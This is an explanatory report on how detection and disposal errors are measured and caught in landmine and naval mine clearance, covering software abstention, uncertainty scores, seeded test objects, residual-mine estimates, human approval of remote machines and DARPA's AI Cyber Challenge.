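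The German screening software uses two thresholds. Its developers set them on older data so that it would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, with an alert for any of the latter in which the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious. In use, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%. The software gave no verdict on the remaining 42% or so, which radiologists read without its help.

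The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists using the software also found 20 cancers in examinations that it had tagged as normal. When they used the software and read every examination, the detection rate was 17.6% higher than without it. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that the rate would still have been 16.7% higher if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, and radiologists chose when to use the software, which the analysis had to correct for. The comparison also leaves out cancers that nobody had found yet.

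If the system abstains on an object in a minefield, deminers still have to dig it up unless they have a cheaper way to check it. Suppose a second sensor costs $10 per object, never gives a false alarm on scrap, and misses 2% of mines. At the earlier prices, it is worth using when the probability that an object is a mine is between about 1 in 98,000 and 1 in 220. Below that range the object can stay in the ground. Above it, deminers should dig at once, because the sensor's misses would cost more than the digging it saved. Abstention is most useful when most of the doubtful objects are probably scrap. If nearly every object is doubtful, the system only adds a step before the digging.

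### An uncertainty score for mine images

A system needs some measure of its own uncertainty to abstain at the right moment. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, tried Monte Carlo dropout on pictures of ordnance. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network, usually only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the network is in use. The researchers ran each image through the network 100 times with different units switched off, averaged the results to get an answer, and used the variance between runs as the uncertainty score.

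The researchers used 5,952 simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, including 5,208 to train the network and 248 for the final test. The network classified every unaltered test image correctly. The researchers then changed the pixels of a grenade image to try to fool the network, in ways a person would not notice.

| Image | Classification | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
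| Clean | Correct | 0.222 |
| FGSM attack, weakest | Wrong | 0.278 |
| FGSM attack, medium | Wrong | 0.434 |
| FGSM attack, strongest | Wrong | 0.555 |
| PGD attack, weaker | Wrong | 2.454 |
| PGD attack, stronger | Wrong | 5.614 |

(FGSM and PGD are two standard methods of altering an image to mislead a network. FGSM does it in a single step and PGD in several.)

The score rose every time the network was wrong, which is promising. After the PGD attacks it was more than ten times the clean value, and almost any threshold would have caught those errors. The FGSM attacks raised it to at most two and a half times the clean value. A noisy training image that the network classified correctly scored 0.839, higher than all three FGSM errors, so a threshold low enough to catch those errors would also have rejected a correct answer. These scores come from a handful of images, and the study does not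 report how many errors a given threshold would catch across the whole test set.

All four classes are also types of ordnance. The network had no class for harmless objects such as tin lids, so the experiment could not measure how often it would misclassify a mine as scrap, or whether a high uncertainty score would have prevented that. Lekhak and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that they tried few dropout settings, that the score may not rise under other kinds of attack, and that it needs testing on real data before anyone sets a threshold. Lekhak, writing for a general audience, describes the goal as letting systems say "I'm not sure" when an image is noisy or ambiguous.

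### When the object is unfamiliar

Even a sharp, noise-free image gives reason for doubt if it shows a type of mine that the network has never seen. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* distinguishes between abstaining because a mistake is likely and abstaining because the input is unlike the training data. Dropout may not help much with unfamiliar inputs.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this by training networks to fit a simple curve, with no data from its middle section. Two other statistical methods became less certain in the gap, as they should. The dropout score stayed about the same there, or in some cases fell. Combining several networks started from different random settings gave a more sensible result, but every network had to be trained. These were toy problems, and the researchers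 say further experiments would be needed to reject the dropout method.

Tests of dropout on images and video give mixed results. In *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026), a network identified fewer than 1% of people's movements correctly when it was moved to recordings from a gym, and dropout did not help pick out its errors, whether with five runs or 30. But in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026), a modified version of dropout did detect unfamiliar images. A network trained on handwritten digits had an uncertainty of 0.33 on ordinary test digits and 19.19 on images from outside the set, though handwritten digits are a much easier case than a rusty fuze in wet leaves.

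The type of network matters too. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) used a close relative of dropout to compare object detectors' uncertainty on photographs and on more abstract pictures such as tattoos. Faster R-CNN's uncertainty nearly doubled on the tattoos, from 0.796 to 1.569. The uncertainty of a YOLO model hardly changed, even as its detection performance collapsed. That is a poor sign for mine surveys, since many teams use YOLO. Object detectors also give uncertainty only for the boxes they draw, so they give none for a mine they miss.

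Some unfamiliar objects look like familiar harmless ones. A system could have been quite confident, for instance, that the damaged grenade at Camp Ellis was a rocket motor. Before relying on a system to abstain from classifying unfamiliar objects, a programme could leave one type of mine out of the training data, plant copies of it and count how many the system dismisses as scrap. Abstaining would be a good result, because deminers would still dig up the mines. To show that the system dismisses fewer than 2% of such mines, the programme would need to plant about 149 copies and have none dismissed.

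## How are misses found after the area is declared clear?

In the field, crews put flags in the wrong place, sensors fail and the soil changes, so the detection rate can fall below the test score without anyone noticing. Programmes keep looking for misses during and after the work. They bury test objects, called seeds, in the land they are clearing, dig up objects they have dismissed, search again with another method, inspect samples of finished land and investigate accidents.

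### Seeds in the working area

A blind seed on a working site tests every step from the first survey to the dig. ITRC's *Case Studies* describes a clean-up of seven acres (2.8 hectares) at Camp San Luis Obispo in California. The first survey picked up more than 16,000 signals. Software removed those that seemed too small or thin-walled to be munitions, which left 6,400 for closer measurement, and the project needed 575 digs. The diggers recovered 165 seeds, three harmless pieces of debris that had kept their original shape, and one real munition, a 37 mm shell. Without the seeds, the contractor would have had only that shell to judge the whole process by.

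Two of the seeds exposed mistakes. The analysts failed to classify one of them as a target because the software merged any two signals within 40 cm of each other into one object. The merged position was less than 40 cm from the seed, so the seed counted as detected. The crew then placed the sensor within 20 cm of the merged position, which was also within tolerance. But the two errors added up, and the centre of the sensor ended almost 60 cm from the seed, beyond the range of about 40 cm within which it could measure objects properly.

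Under the project's rules, the contractor had to analyze why the seed was misclassified before moving on. The team reran the merging with a limit of 20 cm, which split the signal in two. They then measured directly over the seed and classified it correctly.

The other mistake happened during digging. At a spot where the readings perfectly matched a 37 mm shell, the diggers found only a small fragment. A geophysicist noticed the mismatch and sent them back, and they found the shell just outside the 40 cm radius they had been told to dig. Someone had put the flag in the wrong place. The contractor checked the position of every flag and had the diggers return to any that was more than 15 cm off. The shell was a seed the government had planted, but the geophysicist would have caught a real shell the same way, since the comparison did not depend on knowing where the seeds were.

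If the first pass had been final, two of the 165 seeds would have stayed in the ground. Using the final count of 165 as the detection rate for the next site would be misleading, because the seeds were used to help repair the process as well as to test it.

ITRC also describes a project in which a contractor sieved soil from a former Navy site that held too much scrap for a sensor survey. Workers added at least one seed to every 250 cubic yards (190 cubic metres) of soil, and if the team missed a seed, it had to screen or sweep that batch again. Inspectors re-examined 25% of the screened soil, and could cut this to 10% once four lots had passed. After any later failure, they returned to 25% until another four lots had passed. A separate contractor, hired by the Navy, checked 10% of what the first inspectors had approved.

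Four clean lots are weak evidence, though. Suppose one lot in ten contains a single missed munition, and inspectors always recognise one when they see it. If they look at a quarter of the soil in each lot, they have a 2.5% chance of finding a munition in any one lot, so all four lots will pass about 90% of the time.

The seeds were also too easy to find. The screening had to catch 20 mm projectiles, but the seeds were larger than the stand-in for a 20 mm projectile that American projects later adopted. As on a test lane, finding a large new steel seed is little evidence that crews would find a smaller munition, or a corroded or plastic mine. Seeds planted inside a minefield's boundary also provide no evidence about mines outside it.

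### Digging up what was dismissed

Validation digs check real buried objects instead of planted ones, called seeds. ITRC recommends pairing classification with quality-assurance digs of objects that are not on the dig list. These digs can reveal a munition that the planners did not expect and so did not include among the seeds.

Random digs rarely find a missed hazard, as in the earlier example of a site with ten mines. If one of the roughly 5,800 measured objects left in the ground at San Luis Obispo had been a shell, 200 random digs would have had a 3.4% chance of finding it. Digging just below the threshold is more productive because the doubtful objects are there. A few random digs further down are still worthwhile, since a target can rank far below the threshold, as the pipe at Spencer did.

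None of these digs would have revealed a munition behind any of the roughly 9,600 signals the software had removed before the closer measurements. A validation sample has to include signals dismissed at each stage, and even then it leaves out hazards that gave no signal.

### A second search

Searching the same ground again by another method can find missed hazards. After the Second World War, German soldiers cleared about 1.39 million mines in Denmark, mostly under Danish supervision. They then drove armoured vehicles with rollers over the cleared ground, according to *Lessons from the Past* (Evans, 2018). Fifteen vehicles set off mines with their tracks. Evans does not say how much ground the vehicles covered, so a rate can't be calculated.

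The soldiers removed 85,435 Holzmines, which were wooden anti-tank mines. Their metal detectors were little use against these, so they had to find them with long prodders. A second sweep with a metal detector would probably have missed the same wooden mines as the first. A heavy vehicle could set off a mine, but only if it drove over it and the fuze still worked.

### Estimating how many are left

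If a programme knows its detection rate, it can estimate how many mines it missed from the number it found. Suppose teams have found 200 mines and the detection rate is 95%. The total was probably about 200 ÷ 0.95 = 210.5, so about 10.5 mines were missed. Chance alone could easily make the true number of missed mines anything from 5 to 17.

The estimate depends heavily on the rate.

| Detection rate | Mines probably missed when 200 are found |
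|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 10.5 |
| 90% | 22.2 |
| 80% | 50.0 |

If a system finds 200 mines in a site's wet clay, where its true detection rate is 80%, it has missed about 50. A manager who uses the 95% rate from a trial on dry sand will expect only 10 or 11 missed mines. Test targets planted on the site give a better estimate of the rate, provided they resemble the mines.

Two searches of the same ground can give an estimate without any test score. Suppose one detector finds 40 mines, another finds 36, and 30 of the mines are common to both. The first detector found 30 of the second's 36, so its detection rate is about 83%. If 40 mines are 83% of the total, the total is

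40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48.

Together the detectors found 40 + 36 − 30 = 46 mines, so about two remain. To count the overlap, both teams have to finish searching before anyone removes a mine, and the second team must not see the first team's marks.

The calculation assumes that the detectors miss mines independently. Suppose both are metal detectors, and the field also contains 20 buried plastic mines that neither can detect. The counts will still be 40, 36 and 30, so the estimate will still be two mines, but 22 will remain.

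The estimate can fail even when both detectors sometimes find the mines that are hard to detect. Suppose a field has 30 shallow mines, which each detector finds 95% of the time, and 30 deep ones, which each finds 40% of the time. On average, each detector will find 40.5 mines, with about 32 in common. The calculation gives a total of 51, with two or three still in the ground. In fact about 11 remain, nearly all deep. A large overlap therefore doesn't show that both detectors are good, because they may be finding the same easy mines.

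It is therefore better to use detectors that work on different principles, such as a metal detector and a dog. If they tend to find different mines, their finds will overlap little and the estimated total will be too high, which is safer than one that is too low. Programmes can also estimate separate totals for each type of mine and depth, but they can't do so for a type that neither detector has found.

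Records of how many mines an army laid can reveal such a type, because they don't depend on any detector. At Skallingen, on the Danish coast, the records suggested that the army had laid about 72,000 mines. Evans reports that teams had cleared 61,000 by 1947 and another 3,500 later, and that the sea had probably carried off 2,500. That left about 5,000. When Denmark finally cleared the last area between 2005 and 2012, teams found 3,357. The other 1,600 or so may have washed away, or may never have existed, since the records for Skallingen were unusually poor by German standards.

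### Inspecting finished land

Many programmes also send inspectors to search a sample of the land after clearance. Suppose a field contains one missed mine, and the inspectors search a random quarter of the field with a detector that finds 95% of mines. They have a 24% chance of finding the mine. If the field contains five scattered mines, the chance of finding at least one is 74%. Sampling can therefore often expose careless work, but it will usually fail to find a single remaining mine.

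Most of the sampled ground may never have contained a mine. GICHD (2011) cites a study of 15 programmes in which only 2% of the 292 square kilometres they had physically cleared was contaminated. Inspectors would do better to search near places where mines were found, although this won't help them find a mine that lay far from the others.

*Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* (Ekenberg, Fasth and Larsson, 2018) concludes that sampling adds little confidence that a particular area is free of explosives, and that programmes could save a good deal by changing the practice. *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (GICHD, 2012) had already recommended completely revising the UN's sampling standard. *A Review of External Post-clearance Inspection* (Gilbert and Larsson, 2013) reports that the GICHD had worked with a Swedish company to calculate the probability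 that an inspection would find a mine. The studies support each other less than they seem to, because Larsson was involved in both.

Army engineers cleared 266 minefields in the Jordan Valley between 1993 and 2007 without outside quality checks, according to Odibat's *Demining Quality Management*. After accidents injured or killed people in 2007 and 2008, Jordan's national mine action authority went back to check the land. It sampled at least 25% of each area, and up to 75% if it found anything. By the time Odibat wrote, the authority's teams had checked 9.7 square kilometres and destroyed more than 2,200 mines, mine fuzes and pieces of unexploded ordnance.

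That result supports inspecting land when there is already reason to distrust the clearance, but it is much weaker evidence for sampling everywhere. Odibat, who works for the authority, calls external sampling particularly expensive and wants as little of it as possible, combined with supervision while the teams work. On Jordan's northern border, where inspectors supervised the work, about one lot in ten failed inspection and had to be checked again. Odibat does not define a failure, so this is not a rate of missed mines. Quality management there added about 10% to the cost of clearance, compared with nearly 60% for going back to the Jordan Valley later.

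### Mines on released land

The finds in the Jordan Valley average about 2.3 items per hectare. Clearance teams in Cambodia found fewer anti-personnel mines per hectare in 2024, although the Jordanian figure also includes fuzes and unexploded ordnance. The total found in the valley is equivalent to 2.3% of the 95,500 mines it had held. Two accidents had led to the discovery of more than 2,000 items, so a low accident count is poor evidence that few mines remain.

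Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2018* (2018) reports a lower density for later work. In 2017, teams re-checked 1.44 square kilometres of the valley and destroyed 77 mines, about one for every two hectares. Of these, 72 were M14s, which are small plastic mines with very little metal. The army's detectors may have missed them because of the low metal content, but we can't tell without knowing what proportion of the mines originally laid were M14s.

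Jordan declared its clearance complete in April 2012 and, according to Mine Action Review (2019), finished re-checking in 2018. On the northern border, deminers had cleared roughly 10,000 fewer mines than were recorded as laid. Most of the missing mines had probably exploded, moved with floods and shifting ground, or been removed by smugglers and army teams that kept no records, but deminers may have missed some. The discrepancy showed Jordan where to look again, but it would be a bad estimate of how many mines were still there.

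Mines can remain on released land even when the detector works properly. In a 2026 article for *Counter-IED Report*, Keeley, a former British bomb disposal officer, lists the main causes as poor mapping, poor clearance and ordnance buried below the search depth. Seeds can reveal poor clearance but are little help with a misplaced boundary. Keeley proposes setting the boundary from the distances between the items already found. Deminers would keep searching outward for six standard deviations, so that in theory fewer than one item in a million would lie further out.

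This would be more consistent than a rule of thumb, but the one-in-a-million figure depends on the distances following a bell curve. A flood or a second, unrecorded row of mines would break that assumption. The figure also covers only the boundary, and it would barely change if a detector missed half the mines inside. Keeley says that programmes would need to test the idea on data from real finds, and that it does not suit places with only one or two mines.

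Other countries publish the number of mines found but not the area searched, so a rate can't be calculated from their figures. Landmine Monitor (2019) reports that Algerian army units destroyed 668 isolated mines between December 2016 and October 2018. Burundi, which had declared itself clear in 2014, found four between 2017 and 2019. Burundi's low count is reassuring if people have farmed or built on most of the land, but much less so if they have avoided it. Accidents and chance finds can reveal any type of mine, including those no detector would pick up, but only where people go.

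### What remains after a naval search

Demining programmes rarely publish an estimate of how many mines remain, but naval mine hunters routinely make one, because a commander has to decide whether ships can pass. The traditional measure is percentage clearance, the number of mines found divided by the number originally present (Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack, *Combining model based and in situ performance prediction*). Nobody knows how many mines were originally present, so planners have to estimate how effective the search was.

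*A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting* (2021), a study by Canadian and Norwegian defence researchers, divides the seabed into cells of 2 by 2 metres, each small enough to hold at most one mine. It updates the probability of a mine in each cell as evidence comes in. In the study's example, an area of two square kilometres has 500,000 cells and about 15 mines. The sonar search detects 90% of the mines and gives a false alarm in one in 10,000 empty cells.

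| Evidence in a cell | Probability that it held a mine |
|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.003% |
| Sonar contact | 21% |
| Camera identifies the contact as a mine | 93% |
| Charge laid, mine explosion observed | 99.9% |
| Charge laid, no mine explosion observed | 60% |

A contact raises the probability to only 21% because so many cells are empty. The search will produce about 50 false contacts and 13 or 14 real ones.

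A cell without a contact still has a probability of about 3 in a million of containing a mine. Over nearly 500,000 cells, that adds up to 1.5 mines, the 10% that the sonar missed. If they are spread evenly, a ship that crosses the full two kilometres has about a one in six chance of passing within 60 metres, the assumed blast radius, of a missed mine. Midtgaard, Warakagoda and colleagues use the same kind of map in *Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems* to estimate the risk to a ship on a particular route. Their method also works if the navy deliberately leaves some mines in place and clears only a safe passage.

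The map is more useful than a single percentage because sonar works better in some places than others. Suppose 90% is an average of 99% over smooth sand and 81% over seagrass, with half the mines in each. More than 1.4 of the 1.5 missed mines will then be in the seagrass, so ships should keep to the sand. Using real sonar data from a bay off Elba, the researchers estimated that detection was high over smooth sediment, lower in seagrass and very low in the surf. They had no camera images of the nine contacts there, so they made up the identifications to show how the map would work.

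They also compared their method with three others on 40 simulated minefields. In 27 of them, theirs estimated the number of mines most accurately. But they simulated the minefields with their own model and gave their method the exact detection rate in every cell, which no navy would know so precisely.

The estimate also depends on how many mines people expected before the search. If a search that detects 90% of mines finds nothing, the chance that a single suspected mine is still there falls from 50% to 9%, or from 5% to 0.5%. In *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity*, Rosenthal, a statistician at a US Navy research centre, criticises traditional naval methods that treat every possible number as equally likely. He calculates that this is practically the same as expecting a quadrillion mines, give or take a quadrillion. He wants officers to estimate how many mines the enemy could have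 laid and say how sure they are. That is sensible, but a confident officer working from bad intelligence could make an area look safe when it isn't.

### Letting software read the sonar

When software rather than a person searches the sonar images, the estimate of missed mines depends on the software's detection rate, which can be much lower than planners think. DRDC Atlantic (2013), a Canadian defence laboratory, entered its recognition software in a blind test and found that it had detected only 39% of the minelike objects. A navy that found nine mines with such software and assumed a 90% rate would expect one more to remain, when the likely number would be 14. The software is old, but overestimating any detection rate makes the estimate of missed mines too low.

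According to *Imaging sonar performance estimation*, most recognition algorithms cannot assess their own performance, which can fall considerably as the seabed changes. Separate programs can estimate performance from the sonar images. Geilhufe (2019) describes a Norwegian model that does this based mainly on image quality and how cluttered the seabed looks.

Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, measure it more directly by adding simulated mines to the images. Their program estimates the shape of the seabed, places a 3D model of a mine on it and calculates the echoes and shadows the mine would produce. A neural network makes the result look like real sonar data, and the recognition software then searches the altered image. By repeating this many times with mines in different places, the program can map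 where the software finds them. This takes between half a second and a minute per image, so an underwater vehicle can do it during a mission and go back over the areas where the software does poorly.

The simulated mines are blind seeds that cost almost nothing to plant, and they test the software on the seabed it is actually searching. But they only measure how well it finds simulated mines. If real mines are half buried or covered in growth, the map will overstate how well the software finds them. Guerneve and colleagues demonstrate the return visits on a simulated mission and do not compare the map with detections of real objects. Most of them work for the company that makes the vehicle's control software.

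They also found that the map changed with the direction from which the sonar scanned the seabed, so a full picture takes two passes at right angles. Three independent passes that each detect 80% of mines would together miss fewer than one in 100. Extra passes help less than that if the same software reads them all, because it will always miss a mine that it doesn't recognise from any direction.

### Changes that nobody notices

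Detection rates can also fall during a long project as rain weakens a radar's signal, grass grows over surface mines, or a crew moves onto more magnetic soil. False alarms may fall at the same time, which looks like an improvement.

Crews can catch some faults with routine tests. At San Luis Obispo, they checked the sensor on known objects before and after each day's work, and used only measurements taken between two successful checks. These checks would reveal a broken receiver, but not a difference between the soil at the far end of the site and the soil in the test strip. ITRC also warns that dense scrap leaves crews few clean places to measure the soil's response and the sensor's drift.

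Seeds cover more of the process, but they are slow to reveal a small decline in detection. Suppose a programme plants 20 seeds a week and its detection rate falls from 99% to 95%. Teams would then miss five times as many mines but still find all 20 seeds in 36% of weeks. At the old rate they would have missed at least one seed in 18% of weeks, so a manager could easily dismiss the first missed seed as bad luck. Keeping a running total for each season, soil and software version would reveal the decline sooner than weekly scores.

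A software update can change the detection rate. After its blind test, DRDC Atlantic found that removing one constraint from the software improved its performance very significantly, and an equally small change could make another system worse. Before installing an update, a programme can run the old and new versions on stored sensor data from objects that crews have already dug up. If the new version fails to flag a known mine, the programme can catch the error before the update is used in the field. But crews will mostly have dug up what the old version flagged, so the programme still needs seeds and validation digs to find mines that both versions miss.

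## What changes when the machine also removes the hazard?

All the checks described so far rely on someone eventually seeing what the object was. A deminer who digs where a detector signalled can see whether the object is a mine or a tin lid. A machine that blows the object up may leave only a crater, so nobody can be sure the alarm was right. Disposal can also cause errors that a detector cannot make, such as damaging a house or leaving half a mine behind.

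### Errors in disposal

Destroying a harmless object is often the least serious of these errors. In an empty field, it wastes an explosive charge and some time, and adds to the scrap in the ground. The consequences can be much worse in a town. Rabie and Basto explain that crews may have to build protective works from sandbags or trenches, often by hand, and keep everyone outside a wide cordon. Even then, the blast can damage homes. If software mistakes an old boiler for a bomb, a whole street may have to evacuate while a crew destroys it.

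Demolition also leaves explosive residues and heavy metals that can stay in soil and groundwater for decades. RDX, a common military explosive, travels easily in groundwater. Rabie and Basto say that a single explosion may do little harm, but that the harm from repeated demolitions in one place accumulates.

Explosives are hard to obtain in some countries, so some teams burn munitions instead of blowing them up. *New technologies to address explosive hazards in Africa* (2025), by the Institute for Security Studies and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes torches filled with thermite, a mixture that burns at a very high temperature. An operator lights the torch from a distance, and a hot jet pierces the casing and ignites the explosive inside. The method suits mines of all types, mortar bombs, submunitions and thin-walled shells of up to 130 mm. In Libya, a torch burned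 out the explosive in a POM-2, an anti-personnel mine that armies scatter from a distance, without detonating the main charge.

If the jet misses or the fire goes out early, the mine may still contain explosive and a fuze that the heat has damaged. It would then be less predictable for the next person who approaches it. A charge laid too far from a mine can also make it less predictable by breaking the casing without setting off everything inside.

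It can be hard to tell whether disposal worked. In the Canadian and Norwegian naval study described earlier, a sonar contact had a 93% chance of being a mine after camera identification. If a charge then went off without an observed mine explosion, the chance fell only to 60%. These figures imply that a charge would visibly detonate a mine about nine times in ten.

Suppose a drone on land has the same success rate and lays charges on 100 objects, of which 80 are mines and 20 are scrap. The charges will detonate 72 of the mines. The other 28 charges will go off beside 20 pieces of scrap and eight mines that do not explode, and someone has to find out which objects are mines. If the programme records all 28 as false alarms, it leaves eight mines behind. It may also add those mines to the training data as scrap, making the next version of the software more likely to miss similar ones.

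Even this assumes that observers can distinguish a mine's explosion from that of the charge. According to the Institute for Security Studies and ICRC, a Cambodian programme makes 100-gram demolition charges, and some small mines contain less explosive than that. From a safe distance, the two explosions may sound much alike.

The explosive for those charges comes from old munitions. Workers cut open shells and bombs with a remotely operated bandsaw, melt out the filling with steam and cast it into new charges. This leaves both the casing and the explosive for inspection, so there is little doubt about what the object was. But the method only works for munitions that are safe to move, and a person has to establish that they are safe first.

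### Treating every square metre

Flails and soil-processing excavators avoid some of these problems because they do not have to recognise anything. A person marks out an area, and the machine works through all the ground it can reach there. It has no alarm threshold and needs no library of known mines. It can still throw mines aside or fail to destroy them, and it misses any that lie deeper than its chains or bucket can reach.

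A machine that selects targets has to find each mine, recognise it and destroy it. If it finds 90% of the mines, recognises 95% of those and destroys 90% of the ones it recognises, it will destroy

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 77%

of the mines. A flail that destroyed 90% of the mines in its path would leave only 10 out of 100, compared with 23. (All these rates are invented.)

The machine that selects targets does leave a better record, though. Of the 23 mines it would leave, eight or nine would be at known positions where the charge had failed, and a crew could go back to those. The flail's ten could be anywhere in the area, and it may have moved or damaged some of them, so crews would have to search all the ground again. Rabie and Basto report that programmes use machines particularly to prepare and verify ground, and that the machines are difficult to deploy on steep slopes or in dense forest.

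The difference also affects how much each machine would have to decide if it were autonomous. A flail that followed a preset route would not have to judge which objects were dangerous, because the person who drew the boundary had already decided to treat everything inside it. It would still need a way to stop if someone walked in front of it. A drone that laid charges on its own would have to judge every object, and if it mistook a harmless object for a dangerous one, it would blow it up.

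### Who gives the order now?

Most of the "unmanned" machines in recent news reports have an operator. North of Kyiv, an excavator digs up soil littered with unexploded ordnance and feeds it through a grinder. Reuters describes the operator sitting outside the machine in a steel cage a few metres away, watching through virtual reality glasses and steering with a joystick. In Bucha, according to Rabie and Basto, an operator steers a Bozena-5 flail remotely, using pictures from a drone.

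A smaller machine, the DMR-7, blows soil away from a suspicious object with compressed air. Digi24's *Ucraina, presărată cu mine terestre la o scară nemaiîntâlnită*, which retells an October 2026 Guardian report, describes how the operator drives the machine into position from a safe place before it begins to remove the soil. It takes about five minutes to do a job that can take a deminer 45 minutes with a shovel. Some of the digging may be automatic, but a person chooses where to dig, and the machine only uncovers the object. The HALO Trust was still testing it, according to Segye Ilbo's *우크라 지뢰 제거에 드론·AI 투입…위험한 작업도 원격으로*, which retells the same report.

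Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate*, also based on the Guardian's report, says that some safety rules require vehicles to be operated from a distance, although operators say this can be slower than driving them from inside. If so, speed is a practical reason to automate the driving, even if people still choose the targets.

The British Army plans to use machines to destroy munitions as well as find them. New Atlas' *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer* describes a three-stage scheme that included the detection trial in Essex. Sensors and software first detect and classify munitions, then the system marks them and sets priorities. Finally, a robot or a drone carrying a charge destroys them, and a person goes in only as a last resort. The article does not explain whether a person would have to approve each charge, and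 the technical details are classified. An army officer says that the equipment will "remove people from the explosive hazard", but remote-controlled equipment would do that just as well as autonomous equipment.

At sea, disposal is also usually done by remote control. An operator on a ship steers a small underwater vehicle to a sonar contact, checks it through the vehicle's camera and sets off a charge. In the Canadian and Norwegian study's example, only 21% of the sonar contacts were mines, so a vehicle that attacked every contact without this check would destroy nearly four harmless objects for each mine. Software could take over the identification, but it would need to be about as good as the camera check in the example.

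Russian state and pro-government media report several other systems. None of the reports gives test results, so they are better read as claims about what the military is trying than as evidence of what works. VPK.name's *Саперы ВС России разработали устройство для дистанционного разминирования*, a repost from the newspaper Izvestia, describes an operator using a motor on a drone to lower a charge onto a mine. It claims that this raised accuracy to 100% and lets a team destroy up to five mines an hour. Crews used to drop charges from a height, so the 100% refers to how accurately they place the charge, not to the share of mines they find or destroy.

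Stepovoi's *«Тропа» безопасности* (2026), also in Izvestia, reports that drones have begun opening passages through minefields. Lenta.ru's *Российские «Воганы» с «Тропами» расчистят минные поля* (2026), citing Izvestia's unnamed sources, identifies the drone as the Vogan-15, which carries a charge called Tropa ("path"). If it works as described, the charge acts on a whole strip of ground, so the drone doesn't need to select individual mines. In Lenta.ru's *Российские саперы применили FPV-дроны для разминирования* (2026), a soldier describes a more modest use, in which a pilot flies a camera drone up to a suspicious object for a first look.

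Two of the claims concern the Kuryer, a Russian ground robot. TASS's *Russian drones can lift self-destruct projectiles weighing up to 7 kg* says troops clear mines with it, using an electromagnetic trawl. Such trawls are meant to set off magnetic fuzes, so they would leave ordinary pressure mines in place. Sputnik's *Russian Robot With Laser System Burns Explosives Out of Mines* (2026) quotes an expert as saying that a laser on the same robot can burn out a munition's explosive from several hundred metres away, even through 10 cm of ceramic. The article claims the laser works on buried munitions too, but gives no figures for soil and does not say who picks the target.

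| System | What it acts on | What the person does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bozena-5 flail, Ukraine | All the ground on its route | Steers the machine | Rabie and Basto |
| Excavator with grinder, Ukraine | All the soil it digs up | Steers the machine | Reuters |
| DMR-7 air-jet excavator, Ukraine | One suspicious spot | Chooses the spot and drives there | Digi24 |
| British three-stage concept | Individual munitions | Approval of charges not described | New Atlas |
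| Charge-lowering drone, Russia (claim) | Individual mines | Lowers the charge | VPK.name |
| Vogan-15 drone, Russia (claim) | A strip of minefield | Not described | Lenta.ru |
| Kuryer laser robot, Russia (claim) | Individual munitions | Not described | Sputnik |

None of these reports clearly describes a machine that selects an explosive object and destroys it without a person's approval. Militaries may have such machines and keep them secret. Public evidence on what happens when nobody approves each action has to come from other kinds of hazard.

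### Software that repairs flaws by itself

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams had built systems to find and repair security flaws in software. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, reports that the teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on calls to large language models.

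The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and modelled most of these flaws on ones that people had found in the past. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to the code. A system could prove that it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It could also submit a patch, which had to remove the flaw and keep the program working.

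The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams. This was stricter than using only the inputs from the team that wrote the patch, because a patch can block one route to a flaw and leave another open. It was also fairer than the semifinal rule, which required a team to have its own crashing input to get credit for a patch and so disadvantaged systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. According to *PatchIsland*, the organisers also checked the patches by hand after the final.

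DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results.

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Patched | 43 | 11 patches submitted |

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63; 43 is 80% of the 54 found. No single system can have done better than these combined totals, and most probably did worse. The totals don't include a count of wrong patches. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152. The results are more than a year old, and newer systems may well do better.

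DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. The correction raised the share found from 77% to 86%, although the systems had found no additional flaws. Testers need to check their records carefully even when they plant the targets themselves.

Mistakes did little damage because the systems worked in a restricted environment, on copies of programs that nobody was using. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, says that the competition environment had no internet access apart from approved language models and the resources needed to build the systems. If a bad patch broke a copy, the organisers could restore the original. DARPA reported the real flaws to the programs' maintainers, who could decide what to change, so the contest did not test what would happen if software repaired a hospital's live systems without human approval.

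The scoring also allowed for many errors, because the organisers wanted teams to try different techniques. Zhang and colleagues explain that a system with 50% accuracy on a task lost only 6% of its points there, and one with 40% accuracy lost 13%. This leniency makes sense when a wrong answer mainly wastes a developer's time, but it would be much harder to defend if a machine set off an unnecessary explosion half the times it acted.

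The automatic check had limits too. It depended on harnesses, small programs that feed inputs into the software under test. Five of the 53 projects had none, and the organisers left them out of the scoring. A patch can also survive every known crashing input and still be incomplete, which is one reason the manual check was useful.

### Poisoning feral cats

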